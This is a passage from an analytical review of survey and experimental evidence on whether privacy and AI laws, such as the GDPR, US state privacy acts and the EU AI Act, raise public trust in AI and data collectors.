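Pew asked a clearer question, whether people trust particular governments to regulate AI effectively. According to IT-Online, a South African technology news site, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, along with two samples of Americans. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 55 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32 per cent did not.

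If trust in the regulator carried over to AI, countries that trust their regulators more should also trust AI more. The next table covers the countries whose figures Poushter and colleagues single out and that Gillespie and colleagues at Melbourne also surveyed. The last two columns come from the Melbourne survey.

| Country | Trust their own country to regulate AI | Think current AI rules are adequate | Average trust in AI (1 to 7) |
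|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 73% | 5.2 |
| South Africa | about two-thirds or more | 52% | 4.6 |
| Israel | about two-thirds or more | 36% | 4.1 |
| Netherlands | about two-thirds or more | 35% | 3.6 |
| Australia | about two-thirds or more | 30% | 3.6 |
| Germany | about two-thirds or more | 33% | 3.5 |
| Greece | 22% | 35% | 4.1 |

India fits the theory, but Germany, the Netherlands and Australia do not. Most people there trust their country to regulate AI, but only about a third think the rules are adequate, and trust in AI is low. Greeks trust their country to regulate AI less than any other public Pew surveyed, yet they trust AI more than Germans do. Seven countries are too few to settle the question, and the two surveys recruited people differently, but the table does show that trust in the regulator and trust in AI don't always go together. Germans may be confident that the authorities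 would deal with a bad AI system and still not want to rely on AI.

Trust in the regulator also depends heavily on politics. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party are more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Politics also affects how people judge foreign powers. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians of 53 per cent trust in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China. The EU has the strictest AI law of the three, but its lead does not appear to be a reward for regulating, because trust varied widely with political views among people judging the same AI Act. In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17 per cent of people with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43 per cent of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative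 for Germany trusted it, against 78 per cent of everyone else.

In 19 of the 25 countries, people who are more excited than concerned about AI are more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. Either attitude could cause the other.

One analysis does point to an effect of privacy law, though on trust in how companies handle data rather than trust in AI systems. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the Ipsos question about whether companies using AI will protect people's data. People in more democratic countries had slightly less confidence. After accounting for democracy, confidence was around 6 per cent higher in EU countries, and Howell credits the GDPR. That explanation is plausible, and such an effect is what the third premise of the legal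 argument predicts. But EU countries share much besides the GDPR, and the post gives neither the full regression nor a margin of error. Howell doesn't treat the result as a case for more law, and argues that regulation should address real harms rather than soothe fears of a new technology.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that, across 30 countries, 54 per cent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48 per cent trusted their data to companies that use AI.

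### Does distrust come first?

Trust in AI may instead affect how people judge its regulation. People who distrust AI will want more rules for it, so they will probably say the present ones are inadequate. That would produce the same correlation even if no law had reassured anyone.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, treating trust as the cause and opinions on regulation as the effect. People who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive of slowing AI development through regulation and public campaigns, and of outright bans, for example on developing AI smarter than humans. With trust in government and companies held equal, a rise of one standard deviation in trust in AI went with a fall of 0.37 in support for slowing AI and 0.39 in support for bans. These figures shrank to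 0.18 and 0.16 when the researchers also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perceived danger had the strongest link to support, at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans.

By contrast, people who trusted the government more to regulate AI were more willing to support restrictions when the other kinds of trust were held equal, presumably because they thought the government could make them work. Overall, though, the correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI was about zero, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, which offsets this effect. In this survey, trust in AI companies correlated with trust in AI at 0.67, the same figure the Melbourne team found for belief in regulation. Some people may just be more trusting than others, about AI and everything around it.

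A larger and newer survey supports part of this account. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more likely to say that it requires regulation. But trust in technology firms and trust in government made no significant difference, contrary to what Bullock and colleagues found.

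The wording probably explains some of the mismatch. Americans in 2023 were asked about slowing or banning AI, which someone who admires OpenAI has an obvious reason to oppose. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and people who admire tech firms can easily agree with that. Their experiment shows what people who want regulation have in mind. They gave respondents pairs of imaginary proposals that varied at random in purpose, author and scope. Proposals to protect people's safety beat proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points. Respondents also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but each of these advantages was only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, as the reverse account would predict.

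People can want regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate well. In its 2026 report, Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier because Americans are very nervous about AI and have little trust in their government to regulate it. Nearly all of them still want the government to play some role.

None of these surveys can show which attitude came first, but the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Melbourne research offer a rough check. If belief in the rules drove trust, the two ought to move together. The average score for perceived adequacy was 4.0 out of 7 in both years, while willingness to rely on AI fell. So something other than opinions of the law brought it down. Individual countries don't line up well either:

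- **South Korea:** perceived adequacy rose from 3.4 to 4.0, and reliance stayed at 4.1.
- **Japan:** perceived adequacy rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5, and reliance dropped from 4.0 to 3.3.
- **Germany:** both fell, adequacy from 4.1 to 3.7 and reliance from 4.2 to 3.6.

In the published averages for all 17 countries, the correlation between the change in perceived adequacy and the change in reliance is about 0.3. With so few countries, that could easily be due to chance.

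The reverse explanation does no better. If distrust made people think worse of the rules, perceived adequacy should have fallen along with trust, but it didn't. The pattern best fits a third possibility, that people and countries differ in how comfortable they are with AI and the institutions around it, and that this affects all their answers. Two survey rounds with different respondents can't prove this. Studies that track trust before and after a real law takes effect come closer to a proper test.

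### "I would trust it more if…"

Gillespie and colleagues also asked people directly what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to opt out of having their data used, the study's closest item to privacy regulation, drew the most agreement, at 86 per cent. Laws, regulations or policies governing responsible use drew 84 per cent. Taken at face value, these answers imply that privacy law would raise trust among a large majority of people.

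There are good reasons not to take these answers at face value. Agreement was nearly the same for almost every safeguard, with seven of the eight drawing between 82 and 86 per cent. Those seven included staff training and adherence to international standards, which most people can't have a settled opinion about. The eighth, assurance by an independent third party, got 74 per cent. Agreeing also committed people to nothing, and they weren't asked how much more willing they would be. Somebody who went from "completely unwilling" to "mostly unwilling" could honestly agree and still refuse to use the system.

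People are also bad at reporting what changes their attitudes. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that many people answer questions like "does this make you more or less likely to…?" by saying what they already think. In 2017 a polling firm asked voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore had made them more or less likely to support him. About 29 per cent said *more* likely. They probably supported him anyway and used the question to say so, since hardly any of them can have liked him better because of the allegations.

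To test this, Graham and Coppock let a random subset of respondents state their opinion before answering the question about change, which greatly reduced the exaggeration. They also compared people's reports with the true effect of the same information, which they measured in a randomised experiment. The usual question did poorly. Asking people for their present view, and then what they would have said had they not known the information, did better, though people still sometimes got it wrong. A later correction, *Errata*, does not change the conclusion that the usual question gives the wrong direction of an effect far more often than the alternative.

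The Melbourne question requires even more of respondents, because they must predict how they would react to a safeguard they may never have seen. Someone who answers "I would trust it more if I could opt out" may mean only "I want to be able to opt out". That preference could be enough to justify a right to opt out, but it doesn't predict what people would do once they had it.

In one comparison, people's answers about safeguards did not predict changes in their willingness to rely on AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people in the 17 countries who said that such safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 per cent, while the share willing to rely on it fell. Finns were among the keenest on safeguards in 2024, with an average score of 5.8 out of 7. They already had the right under the GDPR to withdraw consent to the use of their data, but their willingness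 to rely on AI was 3.4, the same as in 2022.

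## Did trust rise when privacy laws came into force?

Two teams have followed people through a change in privacy law, with different results. Germans' trust in organisations that collect data did not rise after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but people in California and Virginia shared more of their personal data after new privacy laws began there in January 2023. Neither team measured trust in AI systems, so the results bear on whether a law raises trust in the organisations that hold people's data, but not on whether that trust would carry over to AI.

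### Germany before and after the GDPR

Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021), in *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, surveyed adults in Germany three times in 2018. The first round was in April, about a month before the GDPR took effect, the second in late July and the third from late October. The project's data record, *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, lists 2,095 participants in the first round, 2,046 in the second and 2,117 in the third, and 1,269 people took part in all three. Participants were volunteers from a commercial online panel, though the researchers set quotas for age, gender and smartphone ownership.

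The researchers asked people how much they trusted Google, Facebook, the Federal Statistical Office and university researchers to use their personal data only internally and not share it with third parties. For each, people answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

The GDPR took effect for everyone in Germany on the same day, so Bauer and colleagues had no unaffected group of Germans to study. Instead, they used the April data to compare trust in data collectors between people who had heard of the law and people who hadn't. They then used a difference-in-differences design, with awareness of the law as the treatment, to compare changes in trust from April to July between people who learned of the law in those months and everyone else. Neither comparison showed higher trust among people who knew of the GDPR, after adjustment for age, sex, education, general trust in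 others and concern about privacy.

Across the three rounds, respondents said they had heard of the GDPR in about 61 per cent of interviews. When the researchers asked those respondents to explain it, a third gave no answer that showed they understood it.

In the third round, the team also ran an experiment. A random half of respondents read roughly half a page on their GDPR rights, such as the right to know who processes their data and to have it deleted. A quarter read a text of similar length about airline passengers' rights, and the rest read nothing. Everyone rated their trust in Google and Facebook before and after, and the GDPR text did not raise that trust.

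Jimmy Farrell, a student at Erasmus University Rotterdam, reanalysed the data for his bachelor's thesis and reproduced both null results. Farrell (2021), in *Information is Power*, also gives estimates from his own version of the experimental analysis, which adjusts for each person's trust before reading:

| Trust in | Average without the GDPR text (0 to 10) | Effect of the text | Plausible range (95%) |
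|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | +0.08 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Facebook | 2.6 | +0.07 | −0.02 to 0.16 |

Farrell treats the Google figure as weak evidence of a rise, because chance alone would produce a rise that large less than one time in ten. More importantly, both figures are small. Judging by the published standard errors, the answers had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the Google effect is about 0.03 standard deviations. Even at the top of the range, the text moved trust by less than a fifth of a point on an eleven-point scale.

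Farrell's adjustment matters because the randomly assigned groups happened to differ at the start. Without the adjustment, the GDPR group trusted Facebook 0.26 points more after reading, a statistically significant difference, but most of that gap existed before anyone read about the law.

One weakness of the experiment, which Farrell also points out, is that respondents answered the same trust question twice in one survey. Some may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect, and others may have changed it to please the researchers, which would create a false one. Farrell proposes asking the question only afterwards, which would avoid both problems.

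His other results give little sign of reassurance either. After reading about the GDPR, people were less comfortable with Facebook sharing their data for commercial purposes, by 0.2 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that the text alarmed people, because it was the only significant result among six questions, each put to a different sixth of the sample. If the text had no effect, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Among the 931 people he followed through all three rounds, those who learned of the GDPR during that time were no more likely to open or close a Google or Facebook account.

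### Why the GDPR may not have raised trust

One possible reason, Bauer and colleagues note, is that the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, a few weeks before their first round, and may have made people more conscious of privacy. They also considered whether only people at ease with technology would respond to the law, and found that people with four or more devices reacted no differently from people with two or fewer.

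The GDPR had also applied for only five months by the last round, and the first very large fine against a technology company, €50 million for Google in France, came in January 2019. Respondents could know what the law promised, but they had seen little enforcement. Knowles and Richards would expect no rise then, since they think that people judge an institution by watching it act. The German result therefore counts against the idea that passing a law, or telling people about it, raises trust. It is much weaker evidence about a law that people have watched regulators enforce for years.

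The design also could not detect an effect on people who had never heard of the GDPR. If companies handled data more carefully after May 2018 and trust rose a little among everyone, comparing people who had heard of the law with those who hadn't would miss the increase.

The wording of the trust question could also have hidden an effect. Under the GDPR, Google can share data with third parties if it has a legal basis. Someone who understood the law could therefore still expect Google to share her data, and would have no reason to give a higher score. A question about whether Google would handle her data lawfully might have produced different results.

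### Later surveys

Polls taken after the GDPR took effect in 2018 can't separate the law's effect on trust from other influences, and their results differ on whether trust rose or fell. TrustArc (2019), a company that sells privacy-compliance services, commissioned Ipsos MORI to poll people in Britain a year after the law took effect. About 36 per cent said they trusted companies and organisations with their personal data more since then. *GDPR* (2024), a paper on how workers see the law, describes a 2021 survey by Britain's data protection regulator in which 9 per cent said their trust had increased over the past year, 23 per cent said it had decreased and 68 per cent said it had stayed the same. The 2020 results were similar.

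The different years explain part of the gap, but the questions probably explain more. TrustArc's question linked the change in trust to the GDPR, so people who liked the law could show their approval by saying they trusted companies more. Graham and Coppock found that people often use questions about attitude change in this way. The regulator asked about the past year without naming the law, and the answers were much less positive. Neither poll is a good measure of change in trust, because both asked people to report the change themselves.

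Knowing more about the law does not reliably make people less worried. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, reports that awareness of the GDPR was sometimes associated with less concern about privacy or more willingness to share data. But in the largest survey it describes, of more than 26,000 European internet users, people who knew more about data protection law were no less concerned, and those who knew more about privacy in general tended to be more concerned. A person can worry about data leaks and still think her bank is careful, so concern is not the opposite of trust. But if the law worked mainly by reassuring people, the best informed should be among the most reassured.

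Some critics went further and said the GDPR had failed. ITIF (2019) pointed to survey data showing European trust in the internet at its lowest in a decade, and concluded that the law had "no impact on consumer trust in the digital economy". A fall in trust can't show that the law had no impact, because trust might have fallen further without it. Trust in the internet also depends on fraud, false news and abuse, which the GDPR doesn't address.

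### California and Virginia

*In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) examines what people did, rather than what they said, in response to two American state laws that took effect on 1 January 2023, the California Privacy Rights Act and the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act. Both give people the right to see, correct and delete the data that larger companies hold about them, and to refuse its sale.

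The researchers obtained data from a company whose app gives users points, which they can exchange for gift cards, for uploading their shopping receipts. Users give up personal data in return, because each receipt records what a person bought, where and when, and the company makes money by sharing this information with brands and advertisers. The researchers followed 15,806 users who joined in the first week of October 2022, for 12 weeks before the laws took effect and about nine weeks after.

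An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would compare California and Virginia with the other states, which is valid only if uploads in both groups would have moved in parallel without the laws. The early data gave reason to doubt this, because in three of the weeks before the laws took effect, users in California and Virginia uploaded significantly more than users elsewhere.

Demirci and colleagues therefore used a variant called synthetic difference-in-differences. It gives more weight to users in other states whose combined uploads followed the same path before January as those in California and Virginia, and to the earlier weeks that best represent what came after. The researchers then compared the two states with this weighted group.

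They measured uploads as logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences that a model can add and subtract. Their main estimate was 0.0877, usually rounded to 0.088. To turn it back into a percentage, one raises the number e (about 2.718) to that power and subtracts 1:

e^0.0877 − 1 ≈ 0.092, or 9.2 per cent.

Users had uploaded an average of 4.13 receipts a week, so the 9.2 per cent increase was about 0.38 more receipts a week, or three every two months. They also uploaded receipts from about 5 per cent more different stores. Receipts from department stores rose by 6.5 per cent and those from health-related shops by only 1.7 per cent, which suggests that people remained more guarded about medical purchases.

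The app also lets users link their email or shopping accounts by giving it their passwords, which takes more trust than photographing a supermarket receipt. The share of users with a linked account changed little, rising by 0.35 percentage points from about 3 per cent, according to the working paper. In their presentation slides, Demirci and colleagues give a rise of only 0.2 points.

A similar pattern appeared outside the app, in the Consumer Expenditure Survey. Its government interviewers ask American households what they spend, and record which questions people refuse and whether they raise privacy concerns. The state laws don't apply to this federal survey, yet after January 2023 the share of spending questions that people answered, already 96 per cent, rose by about 1.5 percentage points in California and Virginia compared with other states. The share of people voicing a privacy concern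 fell by 5 points, from about 14 per cent. Both changes were larger among people who had previously answered fewer questions. Google searches for "privacy" also rose in the two states compared with three other large ones.

The researchers conclude that the laws drew attention to privacy and, on balance, reassured people. This is the best evidence that a privacy law can make people more willing to share data. If the finding holds up, it supports the legal argument's third premise, although sharing data is not the same as trusting whoever receives it.

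### How solid is the American result?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Demirci and colleagues also used a "doubly robust" estimator, which compares users who are alike in measured characteristics such as past spending. They estimated the effect separately for users who had been below and above the median in activity before the laws.

| Estimate | Log estimate | As a percentage | Extra receipts per week |
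|---|---|---|---|
| All users, main method | 0.0877 | 9.2% | 0.38 |
| All users, doubly robust method | 0.0525 | 5.4% | 0.22 |
| Less active half | 0.0657 | 6.8% | 0.06 |
| More active half | 0.0059 | 0.6% | 0.04 |

The effect for all users is larger than the effect for either half, which would be impossible if the overall figure were an average of the two. It can happen here because the researchers built a new comparison group for each half, and they warn readers not to compare the halves directly. The gap is still worrying, because the two halves average about 0.05 extra receipts a week, roughly a seventh of the headline figure. If choosing a different comparison group changes the estimate that much, the 9.2 per cent is far less certain than its tiny standard error suggests.

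A further problem with the logarithms is that the user uploaded nothing in more than half of the weekly records, and zero has no logarithm. The percentage therefore depends partly on how researchers work around the zeros. Demirci and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the analysis with plain counts, which gave 0.59 extra receipts a week, or about 14 per cent. Their estimates for all users range from 5 to 14 per cent across methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

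A second random sample of 15,089 users gave nearly the same main estimate, 0.0875, so the result doesn't depend on which users the researchers drew. Because the new users lived in the same states in the same weeks, the second sample can't rule out that something else in California or Virginia that winter caused the result. California, for instance, was sending one-off tax refunds to millions of households at the time. The researchers found no change in spending in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which counts against that explanation. But they calculated their standard errors as if thousands of users were separate pieces of evidence, although only two states changed their laws. An event that affected everyone in one of those states would make the result look more certain than it is.

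The rewards in the app study affect how to interpret its result more than whether the result is valid. Everyone in the study shares data for rewards, so it can't show what people would do without them. The company did not significantly change its offers in the two states, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it paid people more. But the researchers calculate that the company could have got the same increase in uploads by raising the average reward by about two points per offer, which would have cost roughly a fifth of a cent per user per week. They present this as a sign that privacy protection can be as effective as money, although it could equally mean that people who collect points for receipts need very little persuading to share their data.

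The federal survey avoids the problem of payment but has a different one. Demirci and colleagues adjusted for each household's usual behaviour, so only households interviewed both before and after 1 January 2023 can show a change. Yet they describe each household as taking part within a single calendar year, which would leave no such households. Either the description or the analysis must be wrong. The finding is also surprising because people were more open with an organisation whose legal duties had not changed. The researchers think the new laws made people feel safer in general. Another possibility is that something about the interviews changed in those two states.

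California's earlier privacy law is the hardest fact to reconcile with the researchers' account. It took effect in January 2020 and gave Californians their first broad set of privacy rights, but the researchers found no effect in the federal survey on either people's openness or their concern about privacy. The pandemic began soon after and may have hidden an effect. If it didn't, it is unclear why the 2023 amendment reassured Californians when the original law had not. The researchers point out that the receipt app added new privacy controls around the time of the 2023 law, but those controls can't explain why people answered a government survey differently.

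Uploads began to rise about two weeks before the laws took effect, and California didn't start enforcing its law until July 2023, after the study had ended. So people can't have been reassured by seeing companies punished. Publicity, the new privacy pages in the app and updated terms are more likely causes. This is the opposite of what Knowles and Richards would expect, and it leaves open whether the effect lasted after the publicity faded. Demirci and colleagues say their findings cover only the short term, and that people may respond differently when the data are more sensitive.

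### Does stricter law mean more trust across countries?

Comparing countries is a weaker way to answer the question, but it has influenced the debate. In *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use*, written for ITIF, McQuinn and Castro (2018) argue that trust rises when a country introduces basic protection but does not keep rising as protection gets stronger. In their analogy, a bicycle helmet that survives a two-metre fall makes people more willing to cycle, but requiring helmets to survive a three-metre fall would add cost without making anyone feel safer.

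To test this, they compared levels of trust by country, from a 2018 survey by Ipsos and a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, with a law firm's ratings of how strict each country's data protection law was. Trust was little or no higher in countries with strict rules than in those with moderate or limited ones. People in countries with stricter rules were also more likely to say that privacy or security worries kept them off the internet. Internet access, social media and online shopping grew faster in the United States than in the European Union around the time of an earlier European privacy law.

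This evidence can't separate cause from effect. Public worry about privacy is one reason countries adopt strict privacy laws, so Germany could have both strict laws and low trust because Germans already cared about privacy. A law might then raise trust and still leave it lower than in a country where people never worried. The comparison also doesn't account for income, politics or general trust in institutions, which differ between countries. Growth in internet use depends on prices, coverage and how many people were already online.

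McQuinn and Castro admit that there was "not enough data or evidence" for a conclusive answer about trust, but their conclusions are much firmer. They say the conventional wisdom about regulation and trust "is wrong", and they place the EU in the early stages of "Regulatory Hell" two months after the GDPR took effect. ITIF campaigns against strict data rules, and the paper's closing advice to policymakers goes well beyond its evidence. The paper fairly challenges the claim that stricter law always means more trust, but it does not measure the effects of privacy law.

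Their theory is still worth taking seriously, because even these critics think that a country with no protection could gain some trust by introducing a little. If they are right, whether a new law raises trust depends on how much protection the country already had.

### Could both results be true?

The most obvious way to reconcile the German and US results is that the two countries started from different baselines. Germany already had strong data protection law before 2018, and the GDPR replaced a European directive from 1995. Virginia had no comparable general law before 2023. On McQuinn and Castro's theory, more regulation could add little to Germans' trust but a lot to Virginians'. California does not fit this explanation. If adopting a first general privacy law is what matters, the state's 2020 law should have had the larger effect, but the researchers found none. They published one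 estimate for the two states together, and separate estimates would help to show whether Virginia was driving the result.

The two studies also measured different things, trust and data sharing, which often don't match. Bauer and colleagues note that people may give data to an organisation they don't trust because they need a service that nobody else offers. People's stated views on privacy can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. ITIF (2021) describes a study by four economists of users of Alipay, a Chinese payment app, in which people who said they valued privacy more were no less willing to authorise the sharing of their data. ITIF uses this to argue against strict privacy rules, but the finding also weakens the American evidence for the legal argument. If sharing doesn't follow attitudes, an increase in sharing is weak evidence that trust has risen.

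A privacy law could even increase sharing without raising trust. Suppose a user of the receipt app thinks the company is greedy and careless. Before 2023 she holds back her pharmacy receipts because the company might sell the information. Afterwards she can forbid the sale and have her data deleted, so she uploads them. Her opinion of the company hasn't improved, but she has less to lose by dealing with it. This would be a success for the law, and perhaps a better one than persuading her to trust an unchanged company, but it wouldn't show that regulation builds trust.

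The organisations differed too. Germans were rating Google and Facebook a few months after a notorious scandal, and their trust in both was already low. The Americans were using a rewards app they had chosen to join. People may be easier to reassure about a company they have no strong opinion of. This can't be the whole explanation, because the German team also asked about the Federal Statistical Office, which does roughly the same job as the agency behind the American spending survey. Learning of the GDPR did not raise Germans' trust in the Office, while Americans became more open with the federal interviewers.

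Perhaps the results disagree less than they seem to. Weekly uploads varied so much between users that the main American effect, 0.38 receipts, is only about 0.06 standard deviations. The top of the plausible range for Google in the German experiment is also about 0.06. This comparison is rough, because the scales measure different things and reading half a page of text is different from living under a law. But the German experiment was too small to rule out an effect as small as the American one. Both sets of results are consistent with a new privacy law reassuring people slightly, but not with it transforming their trust.

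### The EU AI Act

The studies of privacy law do not test the last step of the legal argument. The AI Act is a more direct test, because it regulates AI systems.

*Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) provides a baseline from before the Act became law. It reports a survey of 4,006 people in eight EU countries, including France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, about their awareness of AI, their attitudes to it and their trust in it. The interviews took place in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Repeating the survey now would show how far opinion has moved, but not whether the Act moved it, because the survey has no comparison group outside the EU and the release of ChatGPT may also have changed opinion.

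A proper test needs a similar country not covered by the EU's AI Act. Britain is the natural choice because it kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI compiled allow a crude comparison. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

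The Act should not get credit for those points. Its first obligations began only in February 2025, so nearly all of the period came before it could have changed what companies do. The Ipsos question is also about benefits rather than trust, and in the Melbourne study, Germans' willingness to rely on AI fell over much of the same period.

Even a careful study would struggle to isolate the Act's effect, because the Act takes effect in stages and companies may extend their changes to British users, as many did with the GDPR outside the EU. The Melbourne survey from the winter of 2024–25 is the most promising starting point, because it asked the same questions in EU and non-EU countries just before the first obligations began. If researchers repeat it after regulators start enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, they could compare trust in AI for hiring, which the Act regulates strictly, inside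 and outside the EU.

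## What happens when people are told they are protected?

Few people read privacy laws. They encounter them through consent banners, privacy notices and website seals, which can either reassure people about a danger or alert them to it. If the mole app opens with "we will never sell your photos", the message reassures users who were already worried about that, but it also makes other users aware that their photos could be sold.

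Survey experiments can show which effect is stronger, but researchers have rarely run them on attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only 12.4 per cent, or about 31, used survey experiments. Some of the best evidence on the warning effect is much older and is not about AI.

### Promises that alarm

In the late 1980s, West German survey firms were getting more and more refusals from people who said their data weren't safe. Legislators were considering a rule that researchers must tell respondents about data protection. Three social scientists tested whether promises of data protection would make people more willing to take part in surveys, and reported the results in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*.

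Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) reasoned that people treat a survey invitation like a conversation and assume the researcher mentions things for a reason. If the researcher volunteers that all answers will stay confidential, people infer that the questions are probably embarrassing. The promise therefore makes them more wary when the topic looks harmless, but can only calm them when the topic is obviously sensitive, because they are already wary.

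In June 1988, researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in Viernheim, a town in Hesse, and invited them to join a study called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters stressed confidentiality and came with a data-protection leaflet. The researchers reached 125 people. Among them, 41.9 per cent of those who got the plain letter agreed to take part, against 22.2 per cent of those who got the leaflet. The gap narrowed later because people who agreed despite the leaflet were more likely to return the questionnaire. The final response rates were 25.8 and 19.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

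An experiment with 48 students in Mannheim helps to explain the refusals. Students who received the leaflet, which was meant to reassure them, expected more highly personal questions and thought their data more likely to fall into the wrong hands. A single sentence promising anonymity did not have this effect, although in an earlier experiment with 159 students even a short promise had put some people off. Hippler and colleagues advised researchers to follow the data-protection rules but not to mention them unless respondents asked or the topic was really sensitive.

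Their experiments were small, and all three used harmless topics. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments on promises of confidentiality, found that stronger promises did not generally improve response. They did improve it slightly when the questions were sensitive, which fits the theory's claim about people who are already wary.

*The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports that formal privacy notices lowered people's trust in a company and their interest in buying from it. This happened even when the notices stressed protections, and even when they mentioned no worrying practices. The title refers to a customer who is safer behind bulletproof glass but may start to wonder why it is there. Most managers the researchers asked expected privacy notices to make customers feel more secure.

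The harm disappeared when people already had a reason to distrust the company, as the German theory would predict. General unease about data doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023), a summary of the research, cites a Pew finding that 79 per cent of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data. Many people in the experiments must have shared that concern, yet the notices still made them trust the company less.

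Leaving out the notice doesn't solve the problem either. In the last of their studies, Brough and colleagues found that people were less inclined to buy when privacy information was conspicuously missing. Once people expect a notice, its absence worries them too. In Ohio State University's *Online privacy notices*, David Norton, one of the researchers, gives the example of Apple's App Store, which shows a label for apps whose developers have given no details of how they handle data.

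### Naming the law

The most direct test with an AI product concerns an invented app called Smart-Scan, which reads a user's email in order to help her write better messages. Laura Brandimarte of the University of Arizona presented the results in Washington in January 2026. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, surveyed 890 people in the United States and 844 in Europe in April 2024. They randomly varied three things:

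- **Default:** the app was either already switched on, or the user had to activate it.
- **Risk:** some people read a more detailed account of the privacy risks, including the risk to everyone the user exchanges emails with.
- **Legal protection:** the company stored the data on servers in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong, which determined whose law applied.

The outcome was whether people said they would use the app, which is closer to reliance than to trust. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

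| Change | Effect on willingness to use the app | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| User must switch the app on | −1.8 points | −6.3 to +2.7 |
| More detail on privacy risks | −3.3 points | −7.8 to +1.2 |
| Servers in the US, not Hong Kong | +7.3 points | +1.8 to +12.8 |
| Servers in the EU, not Hong Kong | +11.3 points | +5.8 to +16.8 |

In the working paper on the same experiment, Gutmann, Brandimarte and colleagues (2025) report no effect of defaults or of the risk text. That is a little too strong for the risk text, because the results are consistent with a small effect as well as with none. The range includes a fall of nearly 8 points, and the detailed warning did reduce willingness to use the app when the team applied stricter rules about whose answers to count.

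The team credits the EU's lead to the GDPR and related laws, but people can associate a server's location with more than its laws. Somebody who doesn't want her email stored in Hong Kong may be thinking of the Chinese government. The comparison between the EU and the United States is fairer, because their privacy laws differ a lot and neither is likely to raise that worry. The gap between them is 4 points, which could be chance because the margin of error is more than 5 points either way. Americans also preferred servers at home. The experiment shows that people care where their data go, but it is much weaker evidence that they reward strict privacy laws.

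People's existing attitudes also mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. The experimental changes accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in answers. A model that added age, gender and attitudes to privacy, risk, other people and algorithms accounted for 30 per cent.

Another experiment described a law directly, though it was about sharing financial data, not AI. Armantier, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing to hide?*, used a New York Fed survey of 1,106 American household heads. A random half read a summary of California's 2020 privacy law, including the right to sue for up to $750 after a data breach. The researchers asked them to imagine that the law applied in their state. Then everyone said how much a credit card company would have to pay them for a year of their bank transaction data.

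On average, the text made no difference. More than half of all respondents wanted at least $2,500 or refused outright. But readers who agreed that such a law would give them confidence asked for less money. The researchers conclude that privacy regulation can make people more willing to share data.

That conclusion is shaky because people weren't randomly assigned to agree. If the average didn't move and the readers who believed the text asked for less, the other readers must have asked for more. The text may have reassured some people and alarmed others. It may also have changed no one's answer and only separated people who would have differed anyway.

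The text did raise trust in financial technology firms relative to banks. But the analysis compares each person's rating of the firms with their own rating of banks, so it can't show whether the firms gained trust or the banks lost it. The half-page on GDPR rights that Bauer and colleagues gave Germans had just as little effect on trust in Google and Facebook.

### Telling citizens that government AI is ethical

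Governments often promise safeguards beyond legal protection. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest of the University of Antwerp tested whether such promises make Belgians trust their government's AI projects. Everyone in their two survey experiments read about three projects: software that spots damaged roads, a system that predicts tax fraud, and the tracking of crowds through mobile phones at large events. Randomly chosen groups then read about safeguards, including independent data lawyers, limits on where the data come from, a civil servant who checks the computer's result before any decision, extra checks for discrimination, and a tamper-proof log of who has looked at the data.

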